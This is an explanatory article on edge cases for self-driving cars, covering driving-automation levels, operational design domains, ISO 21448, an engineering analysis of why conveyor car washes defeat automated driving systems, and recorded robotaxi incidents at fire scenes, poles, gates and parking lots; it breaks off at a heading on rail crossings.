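# Edge cases in automated driving: car washes, other ordinary situations that defeat driverless cars, and how developers test for them

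## What counts as an edge case for a self-driving car?

A self-driving car uses its own sensors, computers and software to drive within limits that its developer sets. Robotaxi companies already run such cars in public service with nobody at the wheel, and the cars handle common traffic well. They still get into trouble in situations that most people drive through without much thought, such as an automated car wash, a lane that a road crew has coned off, a flooded street or the scene of a fire. Engineers call these situations edge cases. Many are ordinary enough that a car can meet one on any weekday, but some are bizarre. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball.

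### Who is doing the driving

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering society SAE International, sets out the usual scale for classifying these systems, with six levels from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2, the car steers, controls its speed, or does both, but a human is still the driver. From Level 3 up, the hardware and software perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, and SAE International uses the term automated driving system (ADS) only for these levels.

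When a Level 3 system meets a situation it can't handle, it can hand the driving back to a person, who must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system must bring the car to a stable state by itself, usually a stop. Engineers call this state a minimal risk condition. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere, at any time. *Edge Cases Are the Final Frontier for Self-Driving Vehicles* (D’souza, 2025) reports that most driver assistance on sale is Level 2 and that the robotaxi company Waymo operates at Level 4. Czarnecki, a researcher whose team compiles edge-case data, told D’souza that no Level 5 car exists and that none will for at least a decade.

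Automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance fall outside the levels because they intervene only for a moment. People still call them driver assistance, which is reasonable because a human remains responsible throughout. Edge cases matter less for driver assistance because a driver who is looking at the road can make sense of a flooded street when the software cannot. At Level 4, an ADS cannot rely on a human driver to take over.

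### From sensors to steering

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, divides an ADS into perception, planning and control in its report to Congress (NHTSA (2026)). Engineers usually draw the chain in finer steps, and a failure can start at any of them:

1. Sensors collect raw signals. Most cars combine cameras and radar, and many add lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A leaf on the windshield or a low sun can blind a camera.
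2. Perception software turns the signals into a list of objects, each with a position, a size and a label. It can miss an object, or report one where there is nothing.
3. Localisation software works out where the car is on a stored map. The map may show an open lane that a road crew closed this morning.
4. Prediction software estimates where everything nearby will be over the next few seconds. The car alongside may swerve across with no signal.
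5. Planning software selects a path and a speed. It can select badly from an accurate picture, for instance by treating the stop sign in a road worker's hand like one on a fixed post: the car pauses, then drives on.
6. Control software converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. On a patch of ice the tyres may not deliver it.

Errors at one stage of this chain can carry over to the next. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, describe a motorway system whose planner receives a new map, object list and road-surface estimate every 50 milliseconds, with predictions reaching six seconds ahead. Their analysis assumes that the map is always accurate and the predictions reliable, which isn't guaranteed on a real road. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a robotaxi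 that was following an articulated bus. Its sensors detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking software kept only the front half, and the robotaxi drove into the back half.

Developers can build an ADS from six separate modules, or they can train one large neural network end to end to turn sensor data into a driving path, with few or no hand-built steps between. Many designs fall somewhere in the middle. With modules, an engineer can check the object list after a bad manoeuvre and see that the pedestrian is missing from it. An end-to-end network may not produce such a list. The developer Motional sees great promise in end-to-end designs but warns that many struggle with complex edge cases and that some give engineers little means of finding out why. Motional has its own product to promote, so its claims call for some caution. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked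 on self-driving safety for about thirty years, suspects that end-to-end training produces sophisticated behaviour with less up-front engineering but that bad habits may be hard to train out, though he labels this speculation. Modules have a drawback too, as Conrad and Schildbach point out, because the interfaces between them are a common source of safety problems.

### The conditions a car is designed for

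No current ADS is meant to drive everywhere. An ADS's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its developer designed it for. Conrad and Schildbach describe an ODD for a group of motorway functions, including a Level 4 highway pilot. It covers German divided freeways with asphalt or concrete surfaces, speed limits up to 130 km/h, air temperatures from −20 to +50°C and wind below force 8. It includes no pedestrians or bicycles, and every vehicle in it drives forward.

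Wrong-way drivers and people getting out of broken-down cars can appear on the Autobahn even if the operational design domain (ODD) excludes them. The ODD only covers the conditions in which the designers claim the car will work. In an aircraft or an ordinary car, a human judges whether conditions have become too extreme to continue, but Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless car has to enforce its own ODD. That means declining a trip that would leave the ODD, and responding acceptably when a sudden event takes the car outside it with little warning. So "that was outside the ODD" is a poor defence for a crash, for example when a street floods while the car is on it.

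### Edge cases, corner cases and the long tail

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, define an edge case as a situation that will come up only occasionally but still needs specific design attention. They distinguish it from a corner case, which is an unusual combination of conditions that are each normal on their own. Their example is an iced-over road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway.

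Some situations are both corner cases and edge cases, but others are only one or the other. If a car handles the icy road, the sun, the traffic and the pedestrian together with no special design work, the situation is a corner case but not an edge case. If the combination is infrequent and produces an effect that none of its elements would produce alone, it is both. A light haze that makes perception fail is an edge case but not a corner case, since a human would barely notice it. Under this definition, an edge case stops being one once engineers have found it and designed for it, so the set of edge cases depends on the car, its stage of development and where it drives.

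Much of the research literature uses "corner case" for what Koopman would call an "edge case". *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, applies "corner case" to any input that makes an AI function behave wrongly, and notes that other researchers use it for rare combinations of input values. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) places corner cases in regions of the training data that contain few examples.

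The same goes for the taxonomy for camera images in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021). It has five levels, and in theory the cases become harder to detect from the top of this table to the bottom.

| Level | What is unusual | Examples from Breitenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The image itself | Glare from a setting sun; dirt or a leaf on the windshield |
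| Domain | The general setting | Piles of snow at the roadside; traffic on the left; a system with only city training on a country road |
| Object | A thing the software has not learned | A bear in a residential street; a pedestrian with a wheeled walking frame |
| Scene | Familiar things in an odd place or number | A fallen tree on the road; a demonstration; a rush-hour jam |
| Scenario | The course of events over time | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer; a first drive onto a freeway |

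The bear and the walking frame are in the same row of the list, which also includes rush-hour jams and joining a freeway. These last two are common on the road, but they count as edge cases because a camera system may have had little or no chance to learn them.

The long tail is the many situations that are each rare but together come up often across a fleet. Koopman (2018) illustrated it in workshop slides with two hypothetical cases, in both of which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles, the developer has seen every kind about ten times and, with luck, has fixed them all. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. A billion miles reveals only about 1 percent of these kinds, and fixing every one of those improves the average only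 from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million. Koopman expects real roads to look more like the second case.

### Three meanings of "rare"

All these definitions lean on the word "rare", and people use it for three different things.

An edge case is ordinarily a situation that is rare per mile of driving, but a large fleet can encounter such situations often. Something that happens to a private motorist once in ten years would happen about once a day across 3,650 cars driven the same way. Rare situations can also affect many cars at once. Koopman, Kane and Black give the example of Halloween, when every car in the fleet encounters strange-looking pedestrians on the same evening.

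A situation can instead be rare in the training data, however common it is on the street. A large city can have road closures every day, but a developer that keeps its data-collection cars away from construction zones will have few examples of cones, barriers and high-visibility vests to train on. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case as whatever the training data lacks or under-represents, even if a resident drives past it daily. The data can also lack combinations of familiar objects. Any good dataset includes poles, pedestrians and stop signs, but what the car should do depends on whether a pedestrian is leaning on the stop sign's pole or holding it up.

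A situation can also be an edge case because developers rarely think of it, so no one writes a requirement or a test for it. Crash records don't reliably reveal these situations, because they mostly cover what human drivers get wrong, not what humans handle easily and software may not. An engineer asked to list dangerous situations will think of ice and darkness well before light haze. For a road closure, most engineers will picture the cones, and fewer will think of a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier and should still obey.

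Koopman goes further and says that any mistake by a self-driving car, equipment defects aside, is by definition an encounter with an edge case. That seems too broad, because a planner can mishandle a situation that the data covered well, and a category that includes every error doesn't distinguish one kind from another. He is more convincing when he objects to companies using "edge case" as an excuse, as though rarity made a failure unimportant. The label is disputed for emergency scenes in particular, which a regulator has said are not edge cases.

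### Hazards when nothing is broken

A car can behave dangerously even when every part of it works as built. Older safety engineering did not handle this problem well. The standard ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a crashed program. Its companion, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses hazards that come from functional insufficiencies.

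A functional insufficiency is a limit in what the system can sense or decide, or a gap in what its designers specified. ISO's 2021 draft of the same standard illustrates a specification gap with a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody provided for it. The insufficiency may go unnoticed for years. A triggering condition is a circumstance that makes the insufficiency lead to unsafe behaviour, such as the car encountering that sign for the first time.

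Koopman's team once found the other kind of insufficiency, a limit in sensing. An early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training included neither rain nor construction zones. The weakness with yellow clothing is the functional insufficiency, and a pedestrian crossing in a yellow raincoat is the triggering condition. Often the trigger is a combination of conditions, as *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes it. For a missed object, the combination includes the object and whatever else made it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

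The distinction between edge cases and ordinary faults is not always clear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places a light detector's loss of sensitivity under ISO 26262 and the scattering of signals by airborne droplets or dust under ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside falls under both standards.

Under ISO 21448, a developer has to find such pairs, evaluate how the system responds to the triggers and show that the remaining risk meets set acceptance criteria. Koopman and Widen criticize this approach for assuming that a developer can write a sufficiently complete specification before release, which the long tail makes doubtful, and for concentrating on crashes. A robotaxi that stops because it cannot safely continue has avoided a crash, but if it stops in front of a fire engine, the delay may harm someone else.

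### The path to public service

Developers usually begin in simulation, where they can run a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone. They then move to a closed course, a private track where they stage events for a car with real sensors and tyres. After that, they test the car on public roads, first with a trained driver ready to take over and then without one, before it carries passengers in public service. The stages overlap, since a new software version normally goes back through simulation while the old one is still on the road.

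Rules are converging on a similar testing sequence. A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal as calling for virtual, track and real-world testing and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

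Each stage of testing exposes different edge cases. In simulation, developers can make a rare event as frequent as they like, but only if someone has thought of it. Closed courses have the same limit. On public roads, cars also meet events that nobody thought of, though developers can't control how often. While a trained driver is aboard, that driver can step in when one goes badly. In public service, more cars drive more miles in more cities, and so meet more edge cases than in all the earlier stages. The draft UN regulation provided for this by requiring manufacturers to keep monitoring their cars after release, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

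## Why is an automated car wash hard for a self-driving car?

In a conveyor tunnel wash, the driver pays, follows an attendant's signals until the wheels on one side drop into a guide track, shifts to neutral and takes their feet off the pedals. The conveyor then moves the car through foam, water jets, cloth curtains, rotating brushes and blowers. At the far end, the driver shifts back into drive and leaves. Most people can do this the first time with the help of a sign.

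In a car wash, an automated driving system would have to do nearly the opposite of what its developers built it to do on a street: approach objects that will touch the car, release the brakes and accept movement it did not command. Stopping is usually a reasonable response when perception fails on a street, but on a conveyor it can cause a collision with the car coming up behind.

No driverless car is known to have taken itself through a conveyor tunnel wash. Discussions of car washes and self-driving cars tend to confuse three problems. The first is that driver assistance can brake a car in the tunnel while a human is responsible for it, which journalists have covered since at least 2016. The second is that fleet operators have to clean expensive sensors, whether or not they use a tunnel. The third is that an automated driving system (ADS) may have to drive past or through a wash, and there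 is little evidence about this beyond engineering analysis.

### Driver assistance that brakes in the tunnel

In 2016, the car-shopping site BestRide found that dozens of models required owners to switch off safety systems by hand before a wash, and that cars could get stuck at the entrance, according to AutoConnectedCar's *AEB & self-driving features cause car wash problems* (2016). The Christian Science Monitor's *Today's high-tech safety systems can't quite handle car washes* reports that Tesla showed Model S owners how to override the automatic parking brake in an introductory video, while Volvo put the XC90's instructions on page 536 of the manual.

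A car that stops at the entrance holds up the queue, but stopping further in can cause a collision. In WardsAuto's *Technology Newer Cars Confounds Car Wash Operators*, Derek Kaufman, whose consultancy surveyed the problem for a trade association, described how this could happen, without referring to a particular crash. If the forward-collision system brakes the car after it has been through the soap, the conveyor's slippery rollers slide under the tyres instead of pushing them, and the next car runs into the stopped one.

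CarBuzz's *Autonomous Cars Have Meltdowns When Going Through A Car Wash* is also about driver assistance, despite its headline. It warns that collision mitigation can brake a car mid-wash, even in neutral, because the radar detects the jets and brushes as obstacles. But in the one case it discusses, the feature that made matters worse was Kia's Auto Hold, which keeps the brakes on after the car stops. Kaufman described another feature that can keep a car from rolling, an automatic shift to Park when someone opens a door. This is a problem at full-service washes, where staff often open the doors to vacuum the interior while the car rolls towards the tunnel.

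Emergency braking at a brush is a perception error, since the software treats something harmless as a hazard. Auto Hold and the shift to Park work as designed, but their designers assumed that a stopped car should stay where it is, which isn't true in a car wash. CarBuzz guesses that the problem will go away once cars can drive themselves to the wash. It could just as easily get worse, because at present a person switches these features off.

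### Car-wash modes and the person who selects them

Carmakers have since gathered many of the settings into a car-wash mode. Tesla's version closes the windows, locks the charge-port door, stops the wipers and silences the parking-sensor chimes. It also turns off the camera-based alarm and the automatic locking when the owner walks away. On a conveyor, the driver still has to put the car in neutral, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla Adds Car Wash Mode in 2021.24.3*.

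Volvo's *Washing the vehicle in an automatic car wash*, part of the owner's instructions for the electric EX30, describes a mode that shuts the windows, stops the wipers, folds the mirrors and recirculates the cabin air. The owner has to disable automatic rear braking separately, before driving up to the wash. The equipment maker WashTec's *Guide taking an automatic vehicle to the car wash* tells drivers above all not to brake on the conveyor. It also recommends switching off the automatic start-stop system, which sometimes activates after the car has been in neutral for a while, and the parking sensors, which otherwise beep at the brushes throughout the wash.

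Two patents describe more extensive car wash modes. In *Vehicle car wash mode*, a processor responds to user input by temporarily disabling active braking, lane keeping, collision avoidance and the automatic wipers. In *Vehicle Management for Car Wash*, a controller disables propulsion and prevents a shift to Park. While the mode is on, the controller monitors the slope, the speed, the rain sensor, a timer, any attempt to change gear and whether the driver is in the vehicle.

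That last check would detect nobody in an empty robotaxi. All of these modes rely on a person to choose when to use them and to supervise while the safety systems are off. A driverless car has no such person aboard, so a developer can't simply copy these modes.

### How fleets keep their sensors clean

Self-driving companies had their own reasons to avoid automated washes. Experts told CNN in 2018 that soap residue or water spots could effectively blind a car's sensors, and that heavy brushes could break them or knock them out of calibration. The sensors on one car could cost more than $100,000. They also needed cleaning more often than an ordinary car's bodywork, because a dead insect or a bird dropping in the wrong place can affect the driving.

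So the companies cleaned their vehicles by hand. Toyota, Aptiv, Drive.AI and Uber told CNN that they used microfibre cloths with rubbing alcohol, water or glass cleaner. In snow and ice, an Uber worker squirted washer fluid onto the camera lenses from a bottle and blew off the residue with air. May Mobility washed the whole vehicle with a cloth and water. Waymo sent its vans to the rental company Avis, which had modified three branches around Phoenix to look after them. Avis said the vans needed special processes and frequent cleaning but would not say exactly how it washed them.

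Some developers were already trying to reduce the need for cleaning by hand. General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise, was building cleaning equipment into its cars, and a startup called Seeva was developing a system to spray heated washer fluid onto sensors. Seeva's chief executive, Diane Lansinger, doubted that such products could reach every camera, radar and lidar on a car with dozens of sensors. She expected manual care to remain necessary for "quite awhile".

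Public information on fleet cleaning in 2025 and 2026 is patchy. A photograph in Search Engine Roundtable's *Cleaning A Waymo* (2026) shows a man cleaning a Waymo inside and out at Google's offices. This suggests that some cars are still cleaned by hand, but it doesn't show how Waymo cleans the rest of its fleet. More is known about Tesla, partly because building permits are public. Tesla's system relies on cameras, and an ordinary Model Y has a washer only for the front camera. Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi has a highly-requested hardware feature* reports that observers noticed washers on the side and rear cameras too when Tesla began offering rides in Austin without a safety monitor aboard in January 2026. The site infers that the monitors may have been wiping the lenses until then. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab has one important piece that AI4 cars might need* (2026) reports a similar side-camera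 washer on an engineering version of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built two-seat robotaxi.

Washers clean a lens between depot visits. To wash the rest of the car, Tesla applied in May 2026 to renovate a 36,000-square-foot building near Las Vegas as a Cybercab car wash. The permit covers a full wash enclosure, according to Teslarati's *Tesla grabs massive Las Vegas warehouse for interesting Cybercab project* (2026). The site also predicts that the washing will need almost no human help, but this is speculation, as the filing shows only a plan. In Austin, a permit for Tesla's robotaxi hub lists a "Cleaning Robot", which ClubAlfa's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet wants to eliminate humans from driving* (2026) identifies as an arm that vacuums and wipes the cabin. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi Hub d'Austin* (2026) adds that Tesla is reportedly developing exterior wash stations that Cybercabs could drive to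 by themselves, but Tesla hasn't confirmed this.

The closest documented precedent for a driverless visit to a car wash was a demonstration in a Munich parking garage in September 2021. *BMW Group is showing Automated Valet Parking for the first time* (Koenig, 2021) promised visitors a driverless BMW iX that robots would wash or charge. Unikie, a Finnish supplier to the project, made a similar promise in *IAA Mobility is Underway in Munich* (Edge AI and Vision Alliance, 2021). BMW's video of the demonstration shows the iX approaching an automated wash inside the garage, according to *Watch the BMW iX Park Itself and Get a Wash* (Carscoops, 2021). It is unclear whether the wash had a conveyor.

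*Premiere at the IAA Mobility 2021* (2021), from the German carmakers' association VDA, explains that sensors in the garage tracked the car's position, steered it and checked for possible collisions. The car needed equipment such as an electric parking brake, assisted steering and a communication unit to respond to their commands. This arrangement suits a car wash fairly well, because sensors mounted outside the spray can keep working while those on the car are covered in foam.

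### From the street to the guide track

A car that had to get through a conveyor tunnel using its own sensors would meet the following difficulties, roughly in this order. This part is engineering analysis, and its figures are worked examples rather than measurements from a wash.

A car wash can cause problems for a self-driving car even before it turns in, because queues back up onto the road, mist drifts across a lane and wet cars pull out of the exit. A developer can mark the site on the map as a place the car must not enter. That would keep a robotaxi out of the tunnel, but it could still meet the queue on the road.

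To enter a car wash, a self-driving car has to recognise that it can drive through a dark opening with strips of cloth hanging across it. Perception software trained on few such entrances may classify the opening as a wall or a closed door. In that case, the limited training is the functional insufficiency, and the hanging cloth is the triggering condition.

Recognising a car wash looks solvable. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is driver assistance, now detects an approaching car wash and offers the driver a button for Car Wash Mode. An owner noticed the feature in version 14.3.3, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Can Now Detect Car Washes and Activate Car Wash Mode Automatically* (2026), and a Tesla engineer replied that he had trained the car to do it. Tesla has not explained how the feature works, but users guess that it combines known car-wash locations with the camera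 view. Mistakes have minor consequences here because a driver who gets no prompt can open the menu. But an ADS that missed the entrance could drive in with its wipers, brakes and collision avoidance still set for the street.

The car next encounters a pay station and often an attendant. Software that has learned traffic lights and police gestures may have no rule for an illuminated sign with instructions to shift to neutral, or for a wave that means "a bit further left". This gap in the specification shows up the first time the car encounters such a sign or wave. The car might wait indefinitely, or creep forward when the attendant wants it to stop. A person elsewhere could advise the car, which is called remote assistance, if the data connection works at the entrance to a metal building.

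Lining up with the track takes more precision than street driving. A car 1.9 metres wide has 80 centimetres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane, but a guide track may leave only a few centimetres around a tyre. The car's body can block a roof-mounted lidar's view of the rails beside the wheels. If foam or standing water also covers the rails, a tyre could climb one. Once the tyre is in the track, the rails guide it, and the steering controller has to stop making corrections, as a person does by relaxing their grip on the wheel when they feel the bump.

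### Neutral, and motion the car did not command

Engineers normally give a driverless car ways to hold itself still, because an empty car that rolls away is dangerous, but in a conveyor car wash the car has to roll. Unless the developer has planned for this, the specification will lack a state in which the ADS is still responsible for the car but does not operate the motor, brakes or steering. The conveyor's first push is the triggering condition. The software may classify it as a roll-away and apply the parking brake, which starts the sequence Kaufman described.

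The car's fallback is also poorly suited to a car wash. On most roads its minimal risk condition is a stop, but a wash tunnel needs a different one, perhaps staying in neutral while the car signals the wash to halt the conveyor. That would require a connection to the wash's controls, or at least a member of staff who is watching and understands the signal.

The size of the error from the wheel sensors depends on the conveyor. In many tunnels, a roller pushes one tyre and all four wheels turn, so the sensors measure the distance correctly even though the motor isn't driving the car. On a belt conveyor, the car stands on a moving belt and its wheels don't turn. If the belt carries the car 30 metres at 0.2 metres per second, the car reaches the exit after two and a half minutes, but a position estimate that relies on the wheels is still at the entrance.

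Satellite positioning would normally correct the car's position estimate, but a metal roof blocks or reflects the signals. An inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, can replace it only briefly. If the sensor's acceleration reading is off by a constant amount *b*, the position error after *t* seconds is ½*bt*². An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of roughly 112 metres after two and a half minutes.

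Navigation software commonly limits drift in its speed estimate by resetting the estimate to zero whenever the wheels stop turning. This works well on a street, but on a car wash's conveyor belt it makes the software treat a moving car as stationary. The functional insufficiency is the assumption that still wheels mean a still car, and the moving belt is the trigger. Because the cameras and lidar detect the walls sliding past, software that relies on the wheel sensors may classify the walls as moving.

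The reverse happens in a bay wash, where the car parks and the brushes travel around it on a frame. The wheels correctly show no motion, but most of what the cameras record is moving.

### Curtains, foam and brushes

Lidar times the echo of a light pulse, and anything close to the sensor produces a strong echo. For surfaces large enough to fill the beam, the returning light falls with the square of the distance, so foam one metre away returns 400 times as much light as an equally reflective surface at 20 metres. In rain, software can discard isolated points as droplets. Many lidars also record more than one echo per pulse, so they may still detect a car behind light spray. Neither technique helps much against wet cloth or a sheet of foam, which can block the beam completely.

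Soap on the lidar's window weakens the signal twice, because the light passes through the film on its way out and again on its way back. If the film lets through 70 percent each way, only 49 percent of the normal signal returns. Because the signal from a wall falls with the square of its distance, a wall that the lidar could just detect at 100 metres would now have to be within 70 metres.

A soap film on a camera lens scatters light and reduces contrast, which fades the edges that perception software relies on. A water droplet bends light and blurs part of the image. A brush can cover the lens completely for a few seconds at a time.

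Automotive radar uses waves about four millimetres long, which pass through fine mist far better than light does, but metal walls reflect them like mirrors. A car ahead can appear a second time, as far behind the wall as the real car is in front of it. The brushes also cause trouble because radar measures how fast things approach. The rim of a brush one metre across, turning 100 times a minute, moves at about five metres per second. If the software mistook that for the speed of an object one metre ahead, it would calculate a collision in a fifth of a second.

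The underlying problem is that the car's perception system has no category for solid objects that may safely touch the car, so it fails at the first curtain or brush. Programming the car to ignore everything close to it in the tunnel would be unsafe, because it would also ignore a worker clearing a jam or a stalled car ahead. A human driver can usually tell a person from a brush, even through a soapy windscreen, and can sound the horn. A self-driving car would need either to make the same distinction or to receive a reliable warning from the wash's own sensors.

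### Back on the street with wet sensors

At the exit, the car has to select drive, restore its safety systems, work out where it is and pull out into traffic, perhaps across a pavement with people on it. Braking and collision avoidance have to be working again before the car reaches the pavement. Volvo's *Activating vehicle wash mode* says the EX30's wash mode switches itself off as the car picks up speed but recommends that the driver turn it off first. A driverless car would need its own rule for when the wash is over. It would also have to allow for a possible jump in its estimated position, by the length of the tunnel, when satellite signals return.

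Blowers rarely remove every drop. The remaining water can dry into spots, and a film that caused no trouble indoors may wash out the camera's picture when the car turns towards a low sun. The functional insufficiency is a contamination check that misses a thin film, and the sun is the triggering condition. If the check does detect the dirt, the car still needs a way to deal with it. Teslarati reports that even brief obstructions can lower the confidence of Tesla's perception software, and that in relatively rare cases the car has to pull over. Usually the owner wipes the camera at the next stop, but an empty robotaxi has nobody on board to do that.

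A brush can knock a sensor out of alignment, which a washer that rinses off soap can't fix. If a sensor turns by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres to one side, about a quarter of a lane. The image may still look clean, so a dirt detector would find nothing wrong. The developer needs a separate alignment check, for instance against a fixed target in the exit bay.

Developers can test for most of these hazards without driving in public traffic. They could rent a car wash for a night, or simulate the tunnel with adjustable values such as belt speed and foam thickness. Simulated foam is only useful once someone has compared it with what sensors record in real foam, so some of the tests below need a real car wash.

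| Stage | Hazard | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the entrance | The car stops at the curtain, or enters with its street settings on | Approach open and curtained bays, garage doors and blank walls, by day and night |
| Paying and obeying signals | The car waits indefinitely or moves against an attendant's signal | Have several attendants direct the car in their own ways; vary the boards and cut the data connection |
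| Lining up with the track | A tyre climbs the rail, or the steering works against it | Start from different offsets and angles, with the rails dry, flooded and under foam |
| Shifting to neutral | The car brakes at the first push, or shifts to Park when a door opens | Push the empty car with a roller at different speeds; open a door while it rolls |
| Riding the conveyor | The position estimate stays at the entrance or drifts away | Carry the car on a belt without satellite signals and compare its estimate with a surveyed position |
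| Passing curtains and brushes | The car brakes for a brush, or ignores a person or a stalled car | Run the full wash with no car behind, then repeat with a dummy and a soft target car on the track |
| Leaving the tunnel | Film, water spots or a misaligned sensor degrade perception in traffic | Turn the wet car towards a low sun on a closed course; shift a sensor by one degree and see whether the car detects it |

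## Which ordinary situations have driverless cars handled badly?

Recall filings, press reports and bystanders' videos show how driverless cars have behaved at fire scenes, rail crossings, gates and parking lots, but there is almost no public record of them in car washes. Most of the recorded incidents involve Waymo, which runs a much larger driverless service than its US rivals, so comparing companies by their number of incidents would be misleading.

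Most of these failures probably began when the car didn't detect something, misinterpreted what it detected, chose a bad manoeuvre or followed a route it should have avoided. Companies rarely publish a full explanation, so most of the causes given here are inferences from how the car behaved.

### Emergency scenes

In a letter to developers of driverless cars dated 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Over several months, the agency had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. Other cars had failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that a driverless car unable to interact safely with first responders is "a danger to the general public".

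Morrison called this inability a "functional insufficiency", the ISO 21448 term for a limit that is present even when nothing is broken. A developer therefore can't answer the letter by showing that every sensor worked. Morrison added that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". This conflicts with Koopman's definition of an edge case, but the disagreement is mostly about the term, since a developer has to design for fire scenes either way.

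The letter names no company and gives no dates or number of incidents, so readers can't use it to estimate how often this happens. According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, the target was clearly Waymo, which then had driverless operations in 11 US cities. Waymo declined to comment. Axios also said that NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation into the issue, though it often does for similar concerns, and that it was unclear how the agency would punish a company for something that can get a human driver fined or jailed. Morrison said the agency would schedule meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions.

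The companies had no federal performance standard to meet. NHTSA has only started to develop one, along with its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter.

The behaviours in the letter probably have different causes. A car that fails to detect a flare has a perception problem. If it detects the flare, the cones and the parked fire engine but treats them as separate objects to steer around, it has misinterpreted the scene. A car that blocks an ambulance may have detected and interpreted everything correctly but still responded badly, because it usually stops when it is uncertain, and stopping leaves it in the way.

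Making the software more sensitive to emergencies also has a drawback. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash in which another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo that had stopped for "detection of a potential nearby emergency vehicle", though there may not have been an emergency vehicle nearby.

A Waymo recall of November 2026 concerns how its cars follow directions from first responders at intersections. It came after a collision in which the officer directing the car was temporarily out of view, according to SicurAUTO.it's *Waymo impazzisce al passaggio a livello*, which relays a Reuters report. Waymo finished the software update on 6 November. A driver who loses sight of an officer behind a truck assumes that the officer is still there and that the last signal still applies. Software that reassesses many times a second who is controlling the intersection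 could go back to obeying the traffic light. If that happened, the failure was in understanding, specifically memory, but the press account doesn't give enough detail to confirm it.

### Smoke

The best-documented case at a fire involves Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, where crews had not put out cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and the firefighters then placed cones across two of the three through-lanes. Zoox's account appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which covers all 105 vehicles running the affected software.

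The filing describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. The entry for the cause is blank. Detection evidently failed first. Smoke is harder for perception software to handle than a parked truck because it has no fixed edge and because cars drive through thin steam and exhaust every day without harm. A developer that filters out such clouds to prevent needless braking could also filter out the smoke from a burning building. People treat thick smoke as a warning about whatever is behind it, even if they can't see flames.

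Zoox first strengthened its operational measures for routing cars away from active fires. It then released new software to the whole fleet on 15 July. Its safety committee had decided on the recall on 7 July, the day before Morrison's letter. Zoox identified no injuries and reported that its review had found no similar event. That is mildly reassuring, but a fleet of 105 cars may rarely encounter burning buildings.

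### Poles, gates and chains

Some failures involve stationary objects. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over in a Phoenix alley to collect a passenger when it hit a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph. The poles in the alley stood at road level, with no kerb between them and the traffic. In June, Waymo recalled the software in 672 cars. According to its recall filing, the risk came from the perception software giving the pole a low damage score, meaning little expected harm from a collision, combined with a map that had no hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface.

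So the car could detect the pole and still drive into it. A damage score is useful because a car that treated every plastic bag as a wall would brake constantly, but the score for this pole was wrong. The map might still have kept the car away from the pole, but it did not. Waymo corrected both the scoring and the map.

A second Waymo recall, in May 2025, covered 1,212 cars whose earlier software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo had counted 16 such collisions from 2022 to 2024, none of which caused an injury, and had updated the whole fleet before filing the recall. A car that has no trouble with a solid gate may still fail to recognize a hanging chain as a barrier. The chain may return only a few lidar points, and the road is visible beyond it, so the way can appear open.

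### Circling a parking lot

In December 2024, Mike Johns took a Waymo to the airport from Scottsdale, Arizona, and filmed it circling a parking lot while he spoke to the company's support line. Waymo told reporters that the detour had delayed him by a little over five minutes and that a scheduled software update had since dealt with the problem.

In the video, the car stays clear of obstacles and takes each turn smoothly, so a test that checked only for collisions would pass it. The fault is probably in the routing. A route planner can repeatedly choose the turn that seems best from the car's current position and still bring the car back to where it started. A human driver would notice this on the second lap, but the software has to check over several minutes whether the car is getting closer to its destination.

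### Rail crossings

Three incidents in 2026 left Waymos on or beside railway tracks, probably for different reasons.

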